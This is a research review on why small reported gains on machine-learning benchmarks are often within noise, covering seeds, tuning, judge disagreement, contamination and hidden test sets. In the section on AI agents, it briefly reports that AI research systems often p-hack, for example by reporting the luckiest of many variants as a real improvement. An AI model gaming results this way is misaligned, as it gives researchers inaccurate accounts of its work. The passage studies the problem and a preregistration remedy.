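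Anand made the comparison for newer benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. In a sample of papers from 2024 to 2026, Anand found 227 that compare systems this way and recovered 157 headline improvements. Of these, 60 were on rating scales that could be converted to a scale of 0 to 5, 53 were differences in win rate, and 44 were on scales that could not be converted. An improvement of 0.2 on MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10, becomes 0.11 after conversion.

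The limits come from about 350,000 judgements. Anand uses the lower of the two limits, with c = 1.96, and breaks the noise into four parts:

L = 1.96 × √(2V)

V = A/q + B/j + C/(qj) + E/(qjr)

Here q is the number of questions, j the number of judges and r the number of times each judge scores an answer. A measures how much the relative strength of two systems varies between questions, and B how much it varies between judges. C measures variation specific to particular combinations of question and judge, and E measures how much the score changes when the same judge scores the same answer again. Adding questions reduces every part except B/j, so the total for a benchmark with one judge can't fall below B, however many questions it has.

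| Collected gains | Number | Median gain | Minimum detectable difference | Gains below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rating scales | 60 | 0.28 | 0.41 to 0.61 | 60% to 73% |
| MT-Bench only | 17 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Win rates | 53 | 7.0 points | 9.8 to 10.1 points | 70% |

The middle half of the 60 rating gains lay between 0.13 and 0.63. The limits in the table assume one judge and each benchmark's usual number of questions. With 30 questions, they range from 0.58 to 1.24 across the four question sets Anand measured. The median gain is below all of these limits. With two judges, the share of win-rate gains below the limit falls from 70% to 51%.

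The percentage for all 60 rating gains is an upper bound, as Anand says. Most of the gains came from benchmarks that Anand never measured, and many benchmarks have scoring instructions that separate systems better than the general ones used in the study. The MT-Bench comparison is a closer match, but its limit also came from the general instructions. When Anand repeated the measurement with MT-Bench's own instructions, the limit at 30 questions fell only from 0.61 to 0.56.

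A larger uncertainty is what should count as noise. Anand's figures imply that, with 80 questions, about three-quarters of V on MT-Bench comes from disagreement between judges. That disagreement is noise if a paper claims its method gives better answers in general. If the paper claims only that one judge rates the method higher, B no longer matters and the limit falls to about 0.25. More than half of the 17 gains would still be below it, but perhaps not all. Also, Anand measured differences among 42 systems built from 14 models, whereas a new method is often a small change to its own baseline. The difference between two such similar systems probably varies less across judges and questions, which would lower the limit further.

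A gain below the limit is unproven but may still be real. Suppose a method has a true gain of 0.17, the median of the MT-Bench sample, and is tested on 80 questions with one judge. The measured gain would be positive about 73% of the time but statistically significant only about 9% of the time.

A small gain also doesn't show that anyone selected it. Anand collected claimed improvements, so the sample would exclude losses even if researchers had reported them honestly. If all the methods were no better than their baselines and a publication filter removed the losses, the half-normal distribution described earlier would give a median gain of about 0.19 on MT-Bench, close to the 0.17 that Anand found. But that match depends on counting disagreement between judges as noise. If that disagreement were left out, the expected median would be about 0.09, and the observed gains would look too large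 to come from noise and a filter alone.

The limits leave out the effect of answer order on win rates. Anand found that a system wins 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge sees its answer first, a larger effect than the median claimed improvement of 7.0 points. Only about 16% of the papers controlled for order. If authors always showed their own method first, they could report a typical gain for a method that was no better than its baseline. Anand's data don't show how often authors put their own method first.

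### The probability that a claim is false

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely it is that a method reported as the best is actually no better than the runner-up. They studied papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference, on either classification (such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease) or segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour). Of the 347 relevant papers, 43 on classification and 131 on segmentation gave enough information for the calculation.

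The median difference between the best two methods was only 0.01 in accuracy for classification and 0.01 in Dice score for segmentation. The Dice score measures the overlap between two outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. The test sets were also small, with a median of 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

For classification, the method starts from two accuracies, a for the winner and b for the runner-up, on n test images. If both methods are right on a share c of the images, then

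x₁ = n(a − c)

x₂ = n(b − c)

are the numbers of images that only the winner and only the runner-up get right. The calculation begins with no preference for either method and updates this starting point with the counts. The result is the probability that the runner-up would do at least as well as the winner on an unlimited supply of similar images. This probability cannot exceed 50%, since the winner did better on the images tested.

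Papers almost never report c, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it by running five types of network on 12 other medical tasks. They assumed the median, 0.67, for every paper where that value was possible. An example with 500 images and accuracies of 90% and 89% shows that the choice of value matters.

| Images both methods get right | Only the winner right | Only the runner-up right | Probability that the claim is false |
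|---|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 55 | 50 | 31% |
| 83.0% | 35 | 30 | 27% |
| 87.0% | 15 | 10 | 16% |
| 88.8% | 6 | 1 | 4% |

In this example c cannot be 67%, because two methods with accuracies of 90% and 89% must both be right on at least 79% of the images. When the assumed value was impossible, Christodoulou and colleagues used the nearest possible one, here 79%, which assumes that the two methods never misclassify the same image. Some images are hard for every method, so the true overlap is probably higher and the probability lower. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with c at 83% and reached similar conclusions. In the example, too, the probability stays above 5% unless the two methods make nearly all the same mistakes.

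For segmentation, the calculation resembles a t-test. It divides the difference in average Dice score by its standard error, which depends on how much the scores vary between images and how strongly the two methods' scores are correlated. Christodoulou and colleagues had to estimate both quantities for many papers.

They found a probability above 5% that the claim was false in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. The probability was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. A claim with a 10% probability of being false is still probably true, so the first pair of figures does not mean that most of the claims are false. None of these probabilities can exceed 50%, so the published figures imply an average between 19% and 38% for classification and between 9% and 23% for segmentation. If the model is right, about 8 to 16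 of the 43 classification claims are false.

These numbers could be too low because the model leaves out selective reporting and run-to-run noise. It treats each published score as the only one obtained, but a claim is more doubtful if the team reported the best of several runs. It also treats each trained network as fixed.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added run-to-run noise to the model. For segmentation, they replaced the squared standard error SE² with

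SE² + δ₁² + δ₂²

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the spreads of the two methods' scores across random seeds. They set both to 0.01, a typical value from earlier studies, whose estimates ranged from 0.002 to 0.024.

More test images make SE smaller but don't affect the two added terms. With an unlimited test set, the standard error of the gain would still be √2 × 0.01, or 0.014. A gain of 0.01 would then have a 24% probability of being false, and only gains above about 0.023 would bring the probability below 5%. With test sets of realistic size, Sanchez and colleagues found that gains generally have to exceed 0.03 to get below 5%, which is three times the median gain at MICCAI 2023.

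These figures apply to comparisons between single trained models, and teams can lower the noise by averaging over seeds. The estimates of δ also come from small datasets, with at most 188 test images, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger ones. Their extension shows that larger test sets are not enough when teams train each method once, but it doesn't give a reliable new percentage of false claims.

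Better reporting would remove much of this guesswork. In the MICCAI sample, 13% of classification papers and 10% of segmentation papers used a significance test, and more than half gave no measure of uncertainty. Anand found that about 46% of papers with judge-scored comparisons gave some measure of uncertainty, and about one in five reported whether the authors had repeated the evaluation. Reporting is better in graph learning, where Ritzert found that the share of papers with standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there.

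### Records and the data for a direct test

The largest sample of gains comes from *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023), which gathered 1,552 improvements to the state of the art on 435 benchmarks from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. The data run to November 2021. Every entry is positive by definition, so a histogram of these gains would jump at zero even if every team published every run.

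The sample helps explain why so many gains are small. Erdil and Sevilla converted error rates to a scale on which halving an error from 10% to 5% counts about as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, because a method with few errors has little room to improve. Even on that scale, each new record on a benchmark tended to be a smaller step than the one before. In their fitted model, the typical step shrinks by about a third each time the number of records doubles. Most benchmarks had only a few records, so the exact pattern is uncertain, and lucky scores could also make later steps smaller. Still, honest work on a mature benchmark would produce shrinking steps.

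Leaderboards that retain lower-scoring entries avoid the one-sidedness of record lists, but a lead in the average score can still be fragile. In *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards. For each pair, Oh checked whether the higher-scoring model's average lead was more than a fifth of the standard deviation of its leads across tasks (a lenient requirement), whether it won on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it stayed ahead when up to a fifth of the tasks were removed. About 52% of the 1,702 pairs failed at least one check. The failure rate ranged from 39% on a set of exam questions to 75% on a set of forecasting tasks.

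These failures are a different problem from run-to-run noise. A model can truly be better on average and still lose on most tasks if its few wins are large, but its higher average then doesn't justify a broader claim of superiority. Oh's sample also consists of pairs of models on a leaderboard, rather than new methods paired with the baselines their authors chose.

Ritzert's collection comes closest to the data a direct test would need. It has thousands of scores from complete tables, many with standard deviations, and it includes baselines as well as new methods. Researchers could therefore use it to compare each paper's headline gain with the differences between older methods in the same table, as proposed earlier.

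The data would need some cleaning first. In a check on ten papers, 99.2% of the results the software extracted were correct, but it found only 63.9% of those it should have found. Authors also copy baseline scores from one another, so the same difference between two older methods could appear in dozens of papers and would have to be counted only once.

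## Experiments on seeds, tuning and repeated attempts

Results tables rarely show how many runs a team made before the one it published. Researchers can, however, train one method many times and measure how large a gain they could have reported by choosing among the runs. These experiments do not measure how often authors select runs in this way.

### The first experiments

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one such algorithm, TRPO, ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016.

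This result was alarming because some papers of the time averaged fewer than five runs, but it is also an extreme example. With a valid test and a random split, a p-value that low should turn up about once in 600 tries, so either this split was unusual or the test understated the noise. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) also compared random groups of five runs and found that, for two algorithms, the groups' averages could differ noticeably.

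Henderson and colleagues also found that a baseline's score depends heavily on details that a paper may not mention. PPO, another popular algorithm, averaged 2,201 on the robot with a small network and −1,180 with a larger one. TRPO with the same network averaged 1,939, 834 or 205, depending on which of three codebases they used. A team could therefore report a large gain over TRPO simply by using a weak implementation of it as the baseline.

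Dodge and co-authors proposed in 2019 that papers report results against the tuning budget, such as the number of hyperparameter settings tried. The budget can change which method looks better. Suppose method A averages 90.0% across settings with a spread of 0.5 points, and method B averages 89.8% with a spread of 1.0. If a team tries one setting of each, A will be 0.2 points ahead on average. If it tries ten of each and keeps the best, B will be ahead by about 91.3% to 90.8%. Both comparisons are fair, and A is the better choice for someone who can try only one setting. But a team that tries ten settings of B and one of A will report a gain of about 1.3 points for B.

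In 2021, Bouthillier and co-authors measured the separate sources of variation on several tasks, with about 200 runs. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tested how far the score can move if only the seed changes. Picard trained a small image classifier 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, at 30 seconds a run. Smaller experiments used longer training and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

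| Experiment | Seeds | Average (%) | σ | Worst (%) | Best (%) | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet, standard network | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 50 | 76.83 | 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 | 0.26 |

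Picard emphasises the gap between the best and worst seeds, which is 1.82 points in the largest experiment, enough by the field's standards to support a publication. But to report a gain that big, a team would have to compare the best run of its own method with the worst run of the baseline. The best of 10,000 seeds scores 0.81 points above a typical baseline run. The ImageNet figures probably understate the noise, because all the runs of each network started from the same pretrained weights.

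Networks trained with different seeds could all be equally accurate on new photographs and just get different test images right. If every network had an independent 10% chance of getting each of the 10,000 test images wrong, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds would be 0.30 percentage points, more than the 0.23 that Picard measured. So the measured spread doesn't establish Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

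### Where the variation comes from

The earlier studies that Coakley and Gundersen (2026) review in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* suggest that no single thing the seed controls, such as the initial weights or the order of the examples, causes most of the noise, so researchers can't remove most of it by holding one thing fixed. Summers and Dinneen found that all the sources have similar effects, and that changing a single weight by the smallest amount a computer can represent may change the result substantially. Zhuang and co-authors found that the effects aren't additive, so removing one source does little to reduce the total noise.

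Fixing the seed may not be enough to make results reproducible. Pham and co-authors found that differences in hardware and software alone could shift accuracy by up to 2.9%, compared with 10.8% for the random steps in training. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* recounts that accuracy ranged from 9% to 99% across 16 identical training runs they made, and that 84% of the 900 people they surveyed were unaware of or unsure about this kind of variation.

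Hyperparameter search adds more variation, because search methods often pick settings at random and different methods settle on different values. The same review cites an estimate that researchers tuned about 45% of hyperparameters by hand in papers at two leading conferences around 2020. Manual tuning attempts are hard to count afterwards, so even an honest team may not know how many it made.

The choice of test items is a separate source of variation in scores. Yuan and Zobel (2025) measured it in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* with a bootstrap, which draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with some items repeated and others missing, and scores the trained model again. Across 100 draws, the F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, usually had a spread of 0.015 or less. They also retrained each model with 100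 seeds. The seed made almost no difference for older statistical methods, but for language models such as BERT the spread was often around 0.1 and reached 0.21.

Some evaluations are random, as when a trained agent plays through a game world. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared agents with and without a memory, and calculated that detecting a five-point difference in score would take 43 seeds. Evaluating each trained agent three times reduced this only to 36. A cruder measure, the share of seeds in which the agent learned a task, needed 93 seeds to detect a ten-point difference, and repeated evaluation halved that to 46. Because the required number of seeds is proportional to the variance, evaluation noise must account for about a quarter of the variance in the score and most of the variance in the cruder measure. Knowing this share helps a team decide whether to use its computing time on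 more training runs or more evaluations.

### Noise and the size of claimed gains

Yuan and Zobel compared seed noise with published claims. The papers on which they based their experiments claimed, for example, that the language model RoBERTa beats XLNet by 0.0132 or 0.008 and BERT by 0.0173. None of those papers reported the effect of changing seeds. Yuan and Zobel found that the standard deviation of the F1 score across seeds was above 0.075, several times the claimed gains, in eight of 11 combinations of language model and task, according to their detailed results (the abstract gives nine).

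Part of that noise comes from failed runs. One RoBERTa model had a recall of exactly 0.50 on every resampled test set, which is what a two-way classifier scores when it labels every item the same. A few such runs among many successful ones will make σ very large. Most teams would notice such a failure and start again, so the noise behind published gains is probably smaller than these figures. Yuan and Zobel object to choosing a seed after seeing results, but discarding a run that fails on separate validation data seems reasonable, since anyone deploying the model would do the same.

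Bethard (2022) argues in *We need to talk about random seeds* that researchers should tune the seed as they would any other hyperparameter. This is fair if they choose the seed on validation data and tune the baseline's seed equally hard. Bethard also examined 85 papers on language processing and found that more than half used seeds in a risky way. The risky uses were relying on a single fixed seed and comparing methods by varying only the seed, so the figure is not an estimate of how many authors picked their best run.

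The largest recent collection of runs comes from Coakley and Gundersen, who trained image classifiers and forecasting models in 186 experiments with 100 seeds each. The table below shows six of the image results, and its last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Network and benchmark | Average accuracy (%) | σ | Best minus worst | Expected gain from reporting the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
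| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 93.56 | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.19 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 0.34 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 92.05 | 0.61 | 3.19 | 0.94 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-100 | 67.94 | 1.41 | 6.58 | 2.17 |
| ResNet101, Oxford Flowers | 81.00 | 1.78 | 9.02 | 2.74 |
| Pretrained ViT-B, Oxford Flowers | 99.56 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.28 |

The three networks on CIFAR-10 belong to one family, yet σ is more than three times as large for ResNet56 as for ResNet110. Borrowing σ from a similar model is therefore risky. Longer training also narrowed the range of ResNet20's scores, from 11 points after ten passes through the data to 1.2 points after 200.

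Forecasting models had more lopsided noise. Each set of 100 runs contained an average of 2.8 unusually bad results and 0.4 unusually good ones. With such noise, picking the best of several runs gains less than it would if results followed a bell curve, but a single unlucky run of the baseline can make a new method look much better than it is.

Scores for large language models can also vary with the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and runs with three different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested. However, the seed had almost no effect on whether the model reasoned in Greek or on how long its reasoning was.

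Seeds mattered far less in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026), which trained small language models from scratch. The seed explained 0.4% of the variation in how well the models predicted text, and training time and settings explained nearly all the rest. The seed's share is low partly because the design included some of the best and worst settings from earlier runs. But the noise was also small in absolute terms. After ten minutes of training, three runs had an average loss of 1.092 and a spread of less than 0.0002. In this kind of experiment, small gains can be trustworthy even from a few runs.

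### How many runs a small gain needs

The formula for the minimum detectable difference can be rearranged to give the number of runs a claim needs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book on improving language models with reinforcement learning, gives it as

n ≈ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Here n is the number of seeds for each method, Δ is the true gain, and the other numbers correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed. Verma's own runs had a σ of about 5 percentage points, so detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

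Reducing σ can take less compute than adding seeds. Verma compared training with the model's weights stored in 16 bits and in 4 bits, and found that σ was about a third as large with 4 bits. By the formula, this reduced the seeds needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7, though Verma did not run these numbers of seeds. Verma had claimed from a single seed that 4-bit training was as good as 16-bit training, and withdrew the claim after doing this arithmetic.

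An estimate of σ from a few runs is itself uncertain. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which measured how much speech models' fairness scores vary between seeds, reports that its six runs determine the required number of seeds only to within an order of magnitude. If Verma's σ of 5 points came from six runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 12 points, and detecting a 5-point gain could take anywhere from 6 to 94 seeds.

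### Paired seeds

One way to get more out of a few runs is to train the baseline and the new method with the same seeds and look at the difference for each seed. If both have noise σ and their scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

When the correlation ρ between the two methods' scores is 0.5, pairing halves the number of seeds needed. Pairing helps only if chance affects both methods' scores in similar ways. If changing one weight can alter the outcome, a new method's scores may have little correlation with its baseline's, even when both start from the same seed. Using the same training data and test items for both methods is likely to help more than sharing a seed.

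Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, combines pairing with two tests and lets a team claim an improvement only if the result passes both. The first is a bootstrap, which resamples the paired differences to produce a confidence interval that must lie entirely above zero. The second is a sign-flip test. If the new method were no better, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the test flips the signs at random and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

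Du tried this with three seeds on small image and text classifiers. In one case, two changes to a news classifier's training raised its accuracy by 1.03 points on average. An ordinary t-test gave a p-value of 0.003, and the bootstrap interval ran from 0.76 to 1.20. But the sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.24, so the claim failed Du's rule.

With three seeds, the rule could not have produced any other result. Three differences have only 2³, or eight, combinations of signs, and when all three are positive, the all-negative combination is equally extreme. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/8, or 0.25, apart from a little random error. Du acknowledges that three seeds make the test this strict and suggests that five or more would relax it, but five still give a minimum of 2/32, or 0.0625, so a result needs at least six seeds to pass.

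The bootstrap alone is too lenient. If three differences are all positive, every resampled average is positive too, so the interval always excludes zero. A method with no true gain will produce three positive differences one time in eight. Du also tested a case with no true gain, but by running two identical copies with identical seeds, so the difference was exactly zero. Giving the copies different seeds would have shown how often each test gives a false positive.

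### A model that never changed

The most direct way to expose a false gain is to run the whole evaluation on a procedure known to do nothing. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this for self-training, in which a language model learns from its own answers. Researchers in this area often count how many problems a model learns to solve and how many it forgets. Xu and colleagues applied the same count to two runs of an untrained copy of the model Qwen3-8B on 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem. The model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine.

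The model was supposed to give its single most likely answer every time, so the results should have been identical. Most of the changes came from how servers batch requests. In a further comparison, sending the problems one at a time reduced changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

Rarely solved problems produced larger false gains. A common measure of new ability takes the problems that the original model never solved in 128 attempts and counts how many the trained model solves at least once. By this measure, the untrained copy gained 7 of 25 competition problems. This happened because a model that solves a problem on 0.5% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

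All seven false gains rested on a single correct answer, so requiring two correct answers reduced the false gains to zero in that comparison. But Xu and colleagues had 11 evaluations of the untrained model, and across the 110 ordered pairs of these, the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the unsolved problems. A single measurement was therefore misleading for the noise as well as for the gain.

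They replaced the cutoff with a statistical test that compares each problem's results with all 1,408 attempts by the untrained model and corrects for the number of problems tested. Some gains passed this test. Training on answers from a stronger model improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model rarely or never solved, while self-training improved results on at most two. So a comparison with a do-nothing procedure can support a claim as well as undermine one. The comparison also takes little extra work in a study with several methods, because each method begins by evaluating the same untrained model.

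The effect of the training seed still needs a separate check. For one form of self-training, the number of problems the model lost the ability to solve for each one it learned to solve ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across seeds. A paper using a single seed could therefore report either a net gain or a net loss, depending on the seed.

### Choosing more than the seed

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices that can distort results, and several of them amount to choosing among runs. One is picking the best of many seeds, which the paper calls a golden seed. Researchers can also get another attempt without retraining, by choosing the prompt, the settings for generating answers, the evaluation code or the part of the benchmark to report after they have seen the scores.

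Evaluation choices can matter more than the seed. According to Leech and colleagues, changing the prompt can add about 10 points on hard tasks, and the language model Llama-65B scored about 30% lower on a standard exam benchmark with one set of evaluation code than with others. Verma describes a trained model that was 16.7 points ahead when it gave its most likely answer directly, but 23.6 points behind when its reasoning mode was on. These choices also multiply the number of scores, so five seeds, four prompts and three ways of generating answers give 60 scores from only five trained models. Because those scores are correlated, the best of them will be less inflated than the best of 60 independent runs.

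Leech and colleagues give an example of a golden seed in which choosing the best of 10,000 seeds produces a false gain of 1.82% on ImageNet. This figure appears to come from Picard, who reported it for CIFAR-10 as the difference between the best and worst seeds.

They intend the list to show that these practices exist, not how common they are. Other evidence on frequency is just as thin. Henderson and colleagues named two papers that had reported only their top few runs, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* noted that several known codebases included code to search for the best seed. Yuan and Zobel think it likely that some researchers try seeds until one works, but they didn't measure this. Picard suspects that much of the selection is unintentional. Each time a researcher tweaks a model and retrains it, chance also affects the new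 score, and the researcher keeps the tweak if the score goes up.

### AI agents and the next model

An AI agent can make this kind of search much longer. Suppose an agent tries to improve the bird classifier and tests 100 variants, none of them better than the original. With σ at 0.25 points, the best will appear to gain about 0.63 points, and the agent may report it as a discovery without intending to mislead. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites two studies which found that AI systems doing research often p-hack without a human telling them to.

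Agents also make the remedy easier to apply. Training the winning variant with ten new seeds would add only 10% to the number of runs. The variant's average gain over an accurately measured baseline would then be close to zero, with a standard error of 0.08 points. The agent would also need new photographs, because retraining with new seeds doesn't test whether the search has fitted the model to particular test photographs.

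Thomas and colleagues designed their remedy for studies in which a language model labels data. Registering a plan in the usual way offers little protection when researchers can rerun a model as often as they like, because they may already know the result. They propose registering the whole procedure, together with rules for which future models qualify, and then running it on the first qualifying model released afterwards, so that nobody can tune the prompt to that model in advance.

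They tested this on two questions with known answers. One asked how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and they took the correct answer to be none. The other asked how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which is half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a result as hacked if it was at least three percentage points too high. In 73.9% of hacked cases on the first question and 72.7% on the second, the same combination did not produce a false result on the next model. They had registered this experiment in advance, and six of seven hacks failed on the first new model.

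Luck may explain much of the food-diary result. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs of days would pick the second day at least 53 times with 31% probability. A hack that succeeded by chance would therefore fail the next time in about 69% of cases, close to the 72.7% observed. The protocol would still have stopped those false results, but it may be less effective against a prompt that reliably biases many models in the same direction.

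The same approach could work for papers that propose a new prompting method or way of organising an agent. Their authors would register the method, the baseline and the benchmark, then compare the method with the baseline on the next model. A failure would be harder to interpret than in the food-diary experiment, because a method can help one model but not its successor.

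## Competitions and new test sets, where losing entries are visible

Machine-learning competitions list losing entries alongside winning ones, which removes most of the publication filter. Many also hold back a second test set until the deadline. A team may submit hundreds of variants and choose one that happened to suit the first test set, but that luck won't carry over to the second. The drop from the first score to the final one is therefore an estimate of how much selection inflated the first score.

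### Two scores for every entry

Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, randomly splits each test set into a public and a private part. Teams submit predictions for all the items without knowing which part each one is in. Until the deadline, they see only their public scores. Kaggle then releases the private scores, which decide the winner.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They were looking for adaptive overfitting, in which people who keep checking their scores on one test set end up with models that do better on those items than on new ones. For the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, they averaged the difference over all m submissions:

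d = (1/m) × Σ (public accuracy − private accuracy)

Strong overfitting would make d clearly positive. In most competitions d was between −2 and +2 points, with values spread roughly symmetrically around zero. Five competitions had larger differences, but one had a split that wasn't properly random and the other four had very little test data. One of those four had only 90 public items, and another drew all its recordings from seven people.

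The best entries have had the most opportunity to adapt, so Roelofs and colleagues also analyzed the top 10% separately. In the four most popular accuracy competitions, the public and private scores of these entries differed by about one point at most. Public scores were too high in one competition and too low in another. The researchers also used a more sensitive test of how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance, especially among the top entries, and less common among teams' first submissions. Mild overfitting would produce this pattern, although the test wrongly assumes that entries are independent.

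Roelofs and colleagues conclude that substantial overfitting is unlikely in ordinary practice. This is reassuring about large gains, but they count an effect of just under one point as small, and that is three times the gain in the bird paper.

The size of the test sets may explain much of the result. The most popular accuracy competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public items. With that many items, the noise from the choice of items is at most 0.1 points, so even the best of 35,247 equally good, independent entries would score only about 0.4 points too high on average. On the bird benchmark's 5,000 photographs, the best of the same number of entries would score about 1.6 points too high. Real entries make many of the same mistakes, which reduces both figures. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

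### New photographs for old benchmarks

Unlike competitions, published research has no deadline at which somebody reveals a hidden test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had already used for almost a decade. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources of photographs, following the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Then they tested published models on the new images.

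| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
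| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the rankings barely changed. To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's old and new error rates into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the wider populations of images they represent. The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the old test set, the second is any difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is chance variation in the new sample. Chance can't explain the fall in accuracy, because with 10,000 images it would rarely shift the result by more than a percentage point.

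Adaptation should hurt later models more, since they had more years of tuning on the same images behind them. But the more accurate models, which were mostly later ones, lost less. On CIFAR-10, the results lay close to the line

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

and on ImageNet the slope was 1.11. A one-point gain on the old images therefore went with a gain of more than one point on the new ones.

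Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. Average accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11.8 points lower than on the original ones, but it was 2.1 points higher on another test set they made from the photographs that labellers most consistently matched to the category. They acknowledge that adaptation may still have inflated all the models' scores by about the same amount, which would not affect the slope.

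The slopes above 1 are also less impressive than they sound, because a harder test leaves more room for accuracy to improve. From random features to the best CIFAR-10 model, errors fell ninefold on the old images and only sixfold on the new ones, so most of the progress was still real.

The results are much less reassuring about small gains. PNASNet's 0.4-point lead over NASNet disappeared on the new photographs. A new test set also can't expose every false gain. Recht and colleagues reused trained models where they could, so a network that was better because of a lucky seed would keep its advantage. A method that won because its authors tuned the baseline badly would probably win again.

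In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) report that studies of several other benchmarks, including ones for handwritten digits and reading comprehension, also found little or no overfitting from repeated use. Most of these studies concern classification, and Liao and colleagues warn that tasks where a model predicts a quantity may be more vulnerable.

### New questions for language models

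Language models' scores can also be inflated because the huge collections of text they are trained on may include the test questions. This can happen even if developers never tuned anything on the benchmark. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on newly written questions resembling those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, while the leading models showed little or no overfitting.

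*VeRA* (2026), a more recent test of this kind, compared the accuracy of 16 models on existing mathematics problems and on fresh variants of them. From the originals to the variants, average accuracy fell by 7.08 points for the 2025 problems from AIME, an American school competition, and by about twice as much for the 2024 problems, which had been in circulation for longer. The drop was again about twice as large for the older problems when two other language models wrote the variants.

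Harder variants alone would not easily explain this, because accuracy did not clearly fall on BeyondAIME, whose problems are at least as difficult but less widely used. It did not clearly fall on GSM8K either, but those problems are so easy for current models that familiarity may make little difference.

If every model's score were inflated equally, the differences between them would not change. But the GSM8K study suggests that inflation is uneven, so an apparent gain of several points could come from one model having seen more of the test. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), however, found that paraphrasing benchmark questions left model rankings largely unchanged. This is a weaker check than writing new questions, since a model that has memorised an answer may still recognise the reworded question.

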